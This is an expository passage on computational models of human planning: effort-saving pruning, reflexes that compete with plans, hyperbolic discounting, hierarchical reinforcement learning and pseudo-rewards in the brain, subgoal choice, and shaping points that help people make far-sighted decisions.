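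Other experiments show that people adjust how far they plan. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues (2016) gave people either 2 seconds or 0.7 seconds to make decisions in a three-step task. Those with less time planned fewer steps and relied sooner on stored values. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that stronger players planned further ahead in a board game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row. Their model of the players also drops moves that look much worse than the best one.

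These results support the idea that people save effort, but they don't show that people prune less after a loss when pruning would lose them more reward. Pruning would do less harm if people replaced the missing part of the plan with a good stored estimate of its value, as a two-step planner does with V(s2). Huys and colleagues tested a model that did this, and it explained people's choices no better than a model that counted the missing part as zero.

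### Reflexes that work against a plan

Reflexes can also interfere with action directly. If a light regularly comes on just before food arrives, a pigeon will start to peck at the light. Pigeons continue to do this, though less often, even when a peck cancels the food. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model this as a competition between what the bird has learned about its actions and an inborn urge to approach signs of food. The bird's net preference for holding back is

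(1 − ω)[Q(hold back) − Q(peck)] − ωV

Here ω (omega) is the weight of the urge, and V is the average amount of food the bird gets per trial. After learning, holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. With a fairly strong tendency to choose the preferred action, the bird holds back on 99% of trials if ω = 0 and 95% if ω = 0.2, but only 38% if ω = 0.8. Because the urge depends on how much food the bird expects, it weakens as pecking makes food scarcer, so the bird never loses all of its food.

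In this model, the reflex and the learned behaviour serve the same goal, but the reflex looks short-sighted because it allows only a few responses, mostly approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues cite Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the other side of a fence. A dog released far from the food ran around the fence to reach it, while a dog released close by ran straight at the fence and got nothing. Similarly, a person on the way to work may turn aside for a cream bun in a bakery window, or choose a route that passes the bakery.

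On this view, willpower means reducing ω so that learned or planned behaviour overrides the reflex. Dayan and colleagues expected this to be easier when a person plans explicitly, because the plan then includes the reflex's harmful result. Aversive pruning may limit this protection, since it can stop the planning before it reaches that result.

### Preferences that reverse with time

Another explanation for abandoned plans is that people don't discount at a constant rate. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay of D days has a present value of

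A/(1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls. Suppose k = 0.5, and a person can have either 4 units on one day or 10 units five days later. The table compares this person with an agent that discounts by a factor of γ = 0.9 per day.

| Time of decision | Hyperbolic: 4 units | Hyperbolic: 10 units | γ = 0.9: 4 units | γ = 0.9: 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the smaller reward | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.39 | 2.06 |
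| When the smaller reward is available | 4 | 2.86 | 4 | 5.90 |

Ten days ahead, the hyperbolic discounter intends to wait for the larger reward. The preference switches about 1.3 days before the smaller reward of 4 units becomes available, and the person takes the 4 units once they are available. A constant discount factor γ can't cause this reversal, because an extra day of delay multiplies both values by the same number. An agent with γ below about 0.83 prefers the 4 units at both times.

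The same numbers apply to a person who puts off an errand. If the errand takes 4 units of effort and brings a reward of 10 units five days later, it is worth 1.18 − 0.67 = +0.51 when the person plans it ten days ahead. On the day itself it is worth 2.86 − 4 = −1.14, so the person doesn't do it and may plan it again for a later date.

Ordinary TD learning depends on the identity Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which doesn't hold for hyperbolic discounting. But a group of ordinary learners with different discount factors can approximate hyperbolic discounting. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward of 1 after D steps is 1/(1 + D), which is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish proposed a model of this kind in 2009. The finding that dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates makes the model more plausible, though it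 doesn't show that the brain averages their signals.

Some reversals may instead come from reflexes, since a nearby cake triggers approach and a distant one doesn't. If so, hiding the cake should help, even though it wouldn't change how steeply a person discounts. Dayan and colleagues don't think reflexes explain every case, because people also depart from constant discounting in abstract judgments, where there is nothing to approach.

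### Why people divide long plans

People can make planning easier by dividing a long sequence of moves into shorter ones. Faulkner and colleagues describe a later finding from the six-box task, in which people tended to split sequences of more than three moves into parts and to reuse solutions they had found before. There are 256 possible eight-move sequences to check, but two separate four-move problems have only 16 each, or 32 in total. Splitting works only if the box where the two parts meet lies on a good route.

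Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, point out that subgoals also help people plan with limited memory. They simulated planners that had a 10% chance of losing their place at each step of a plan. Such a planner gets through seven separate choices 48% of the time. If it can group those choices into two familiar routines and predict where each one ends, the plan has only two steps and succeeds 81% of the time. Similarly, a person can plan to cook pasta for dinner without thinking about when to turn the tap on and off.

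### Looking for pseudo-rewards in the brain

If the brain uses something like the pseudo-rewards of hierarchical reinforcement learning, it should respond when progress towards a subgoal changes unexpectedly, even if the prospects for the final goal stay the same.

*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a video game in which people drove a truck to a package and then to a house. The package sometimes jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. Suppose the package is 4 units from the truck and 8 from the house, and jumps to a place 7 units from the truck and 5 from the house. The trip is still 12 units, so the expected reward for the delivery hasn't changed, but the subgoal of reaching the package is now farther away.

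They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine people during such jumps. Compared with jumps that changed neither distance, these produced a negative wave like the one that follows disappointing results, but later than usual. In brain scans of 30 people, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, increased with the added distance to the package. This held after the researchers accounted for how far the package had jumped. In another 14 people, jumps that brought the package closer raised activity in the right nucleus accumbens, but not the left.

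These responses would be ordinary reward prediction errors if people enjoyed reaching the package. To check this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between two packages at different distances. The length of the whole trip strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. People therefore did not seem to value reaching the package sooner for its own sake. This is consistent with what the theory requires of a pseudo-reward.

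Carlos Diuk and colleagues (2013) used a gambling task in which a single result could be better than expected at one level of the task and worse at the other. They found separate signals for the two levels in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the ventral tegmental area.

Mas-Herrero (2019) notes that a later study by Ribas-Fernandes's group could not replicate the group's earlier finding in the ventral striatum. The later study did find that the medial prefrontal cortex responded to unexpected progress towards a subgoal, but when the prospects for the final goal changed at the same time, the response reflected only the final goal.

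Mas-Herrero also warns that pseudo-rewards may make people prefer options that bring no benefit. Participants in that study came to favour the option that reached a subgoal more often, even though it paid no more money. In the delivery task, by contrast, participants showed no such preference. Whether people keep pseudo-rewards separate from real ones, as a hierarchical agent does by design, may therefore depend on the task.

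Players in the delivery task already knew how to drive to the package, so the experiment also can't show that the signal teaches anyone how to reach a subgoal. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Rasmussen, Voelker and Eliasmith, 2017) describes a network of simulated neurons that learns at both levels despite noise and unpredictable delays. The model shows that neurons could do the calculation, but it doesn't show that the brain does.

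### Which subgoals people choose

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Alec Solway and colleagues (2014) proposed that the best way to divide tasks is the one that gives the shortest description of the solutions to all the tasks an agent is likely to face. For example, if many trips cross the same bridge, an agent can describe each one briefly as "go to the bridge" followed by the rest of the route.

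They ran four experiments to see whether people find such divisions for themselves. In one, people learned a network of places by making deliveries, without seeing a full map. When asked where they would put a bus stop, they tended to choose places that joined two well-connected areas. These bottlenecks are like the doorways that subgoal-finding programs look for. Another experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Two solutions to it can be equally short but cross a different number of boundaries between parts of the problem.

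Most theories predict that people will choose an obvious bottleneck in a network as a subgoal, so networks that have one can't separate the theories well. For *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost* (2023), Carlos Correa and colleagues therefore tested 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks. In their theory, a good subgoal reduces the work of planning without making the resulting route much worse, so the best subgoal depends on both the network and how the person searches for a route.

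People's choices fitted this theory better than two alternatives, but a simpler rule fitted even better: choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. Correa and colleagues had compared theories on 11,117 networks and found that this rule approximates their theory's choices. People may therefore get much of the benefit without calculating how much planning each subgoal would save. The results don't show that people do this calculation, since someone who just notices busy junctions would choose many of the same places.

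These networks had no large losses. A central place is a poor subgoal if reaching it means taking large losses, as with the hallway option that ran straight through the region of losses. The experiments therefore do not show whether people take such losses into account when they choose subgoals.

### Points for far-sighted choices

Reward shaping can also help people directly. Falk Lieder and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*, calculated the long-term value of each choice and showed it to people as points. Without discounting, the points for a move are

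r + V∗(s′) − V∗(s)

This is the ideal potential from the shaping theorem. Suppose a player in a game like the six-box task has two moves left. One key loses 70 and leads to a gain of 140, while the other wins 20 and leads to nothing more. The best total is 70, so the points are:

- Losing 70 and moving to a state worth 140 gives −70 + 140 − 70 = 0 points.
- Winning 20 and moving to a state worth nothing gives 20 + 0 − 70 = −50 points.

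The better move now has the higher immediate score, so a player who looks only one move ahead chooses correctly. A player who prunes at large losses no longer sees one on the best route.

Lieder and Tom Griffiths had tested the idea in 2016 and found that points calculated this way helped people make less short-sighted decisions and avoided the problems of less principled incentives. The 2019 paper reports four increasingly realistic experiments, from planning games to lists of real work. With the points, people made better decisions faster, procrastinated less, finished more of their work on time and spent less time on unimportant tasks.

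Calculating exact points for a real to-do list becomes impractical as the list grows. If each task is either done or not done, 20 tasks have more than a million possible combinations. Jugoslav Stojcheski and colleagues (2020) developed a faster method for longer lists. Any such method also requires estimates of how long each task takes and how much it matters, and points based on poor estimates will guide the user towards the wrong task.

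The calculation is the same for a person as for a machine, but the points may work differently. A TD learner treats them as reward, but a person can read them as advice and choose the highest number. Removing the points would help distinguish these two uses. A learner that has finished training with potential-based shaping ranks the actions in each state correctly, so it would keep choosing well at first. Someone who had only followed the numbers would go back to their old choices.

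The shaping theorem's condition on the discount factor also matters here because Lieder and colleagues' points reflect a far-sighted objective, however much the person discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the errand has V∗(s0) = 8 and V∗(s1) = 10, so starting earns −2 + 10 − 8 = 0 points and refusing earns −8. Every later step earns 0. An agent with γ = 0.5 that treats the points as its reward therefore starts the errand, even though the errand is worth −0.75 under its own discounting. If a person wants the later payment but fails to plan that far, the points serve a goal they already have, but they replace the goal of someone who really prefers the free evening with the designer's goal.
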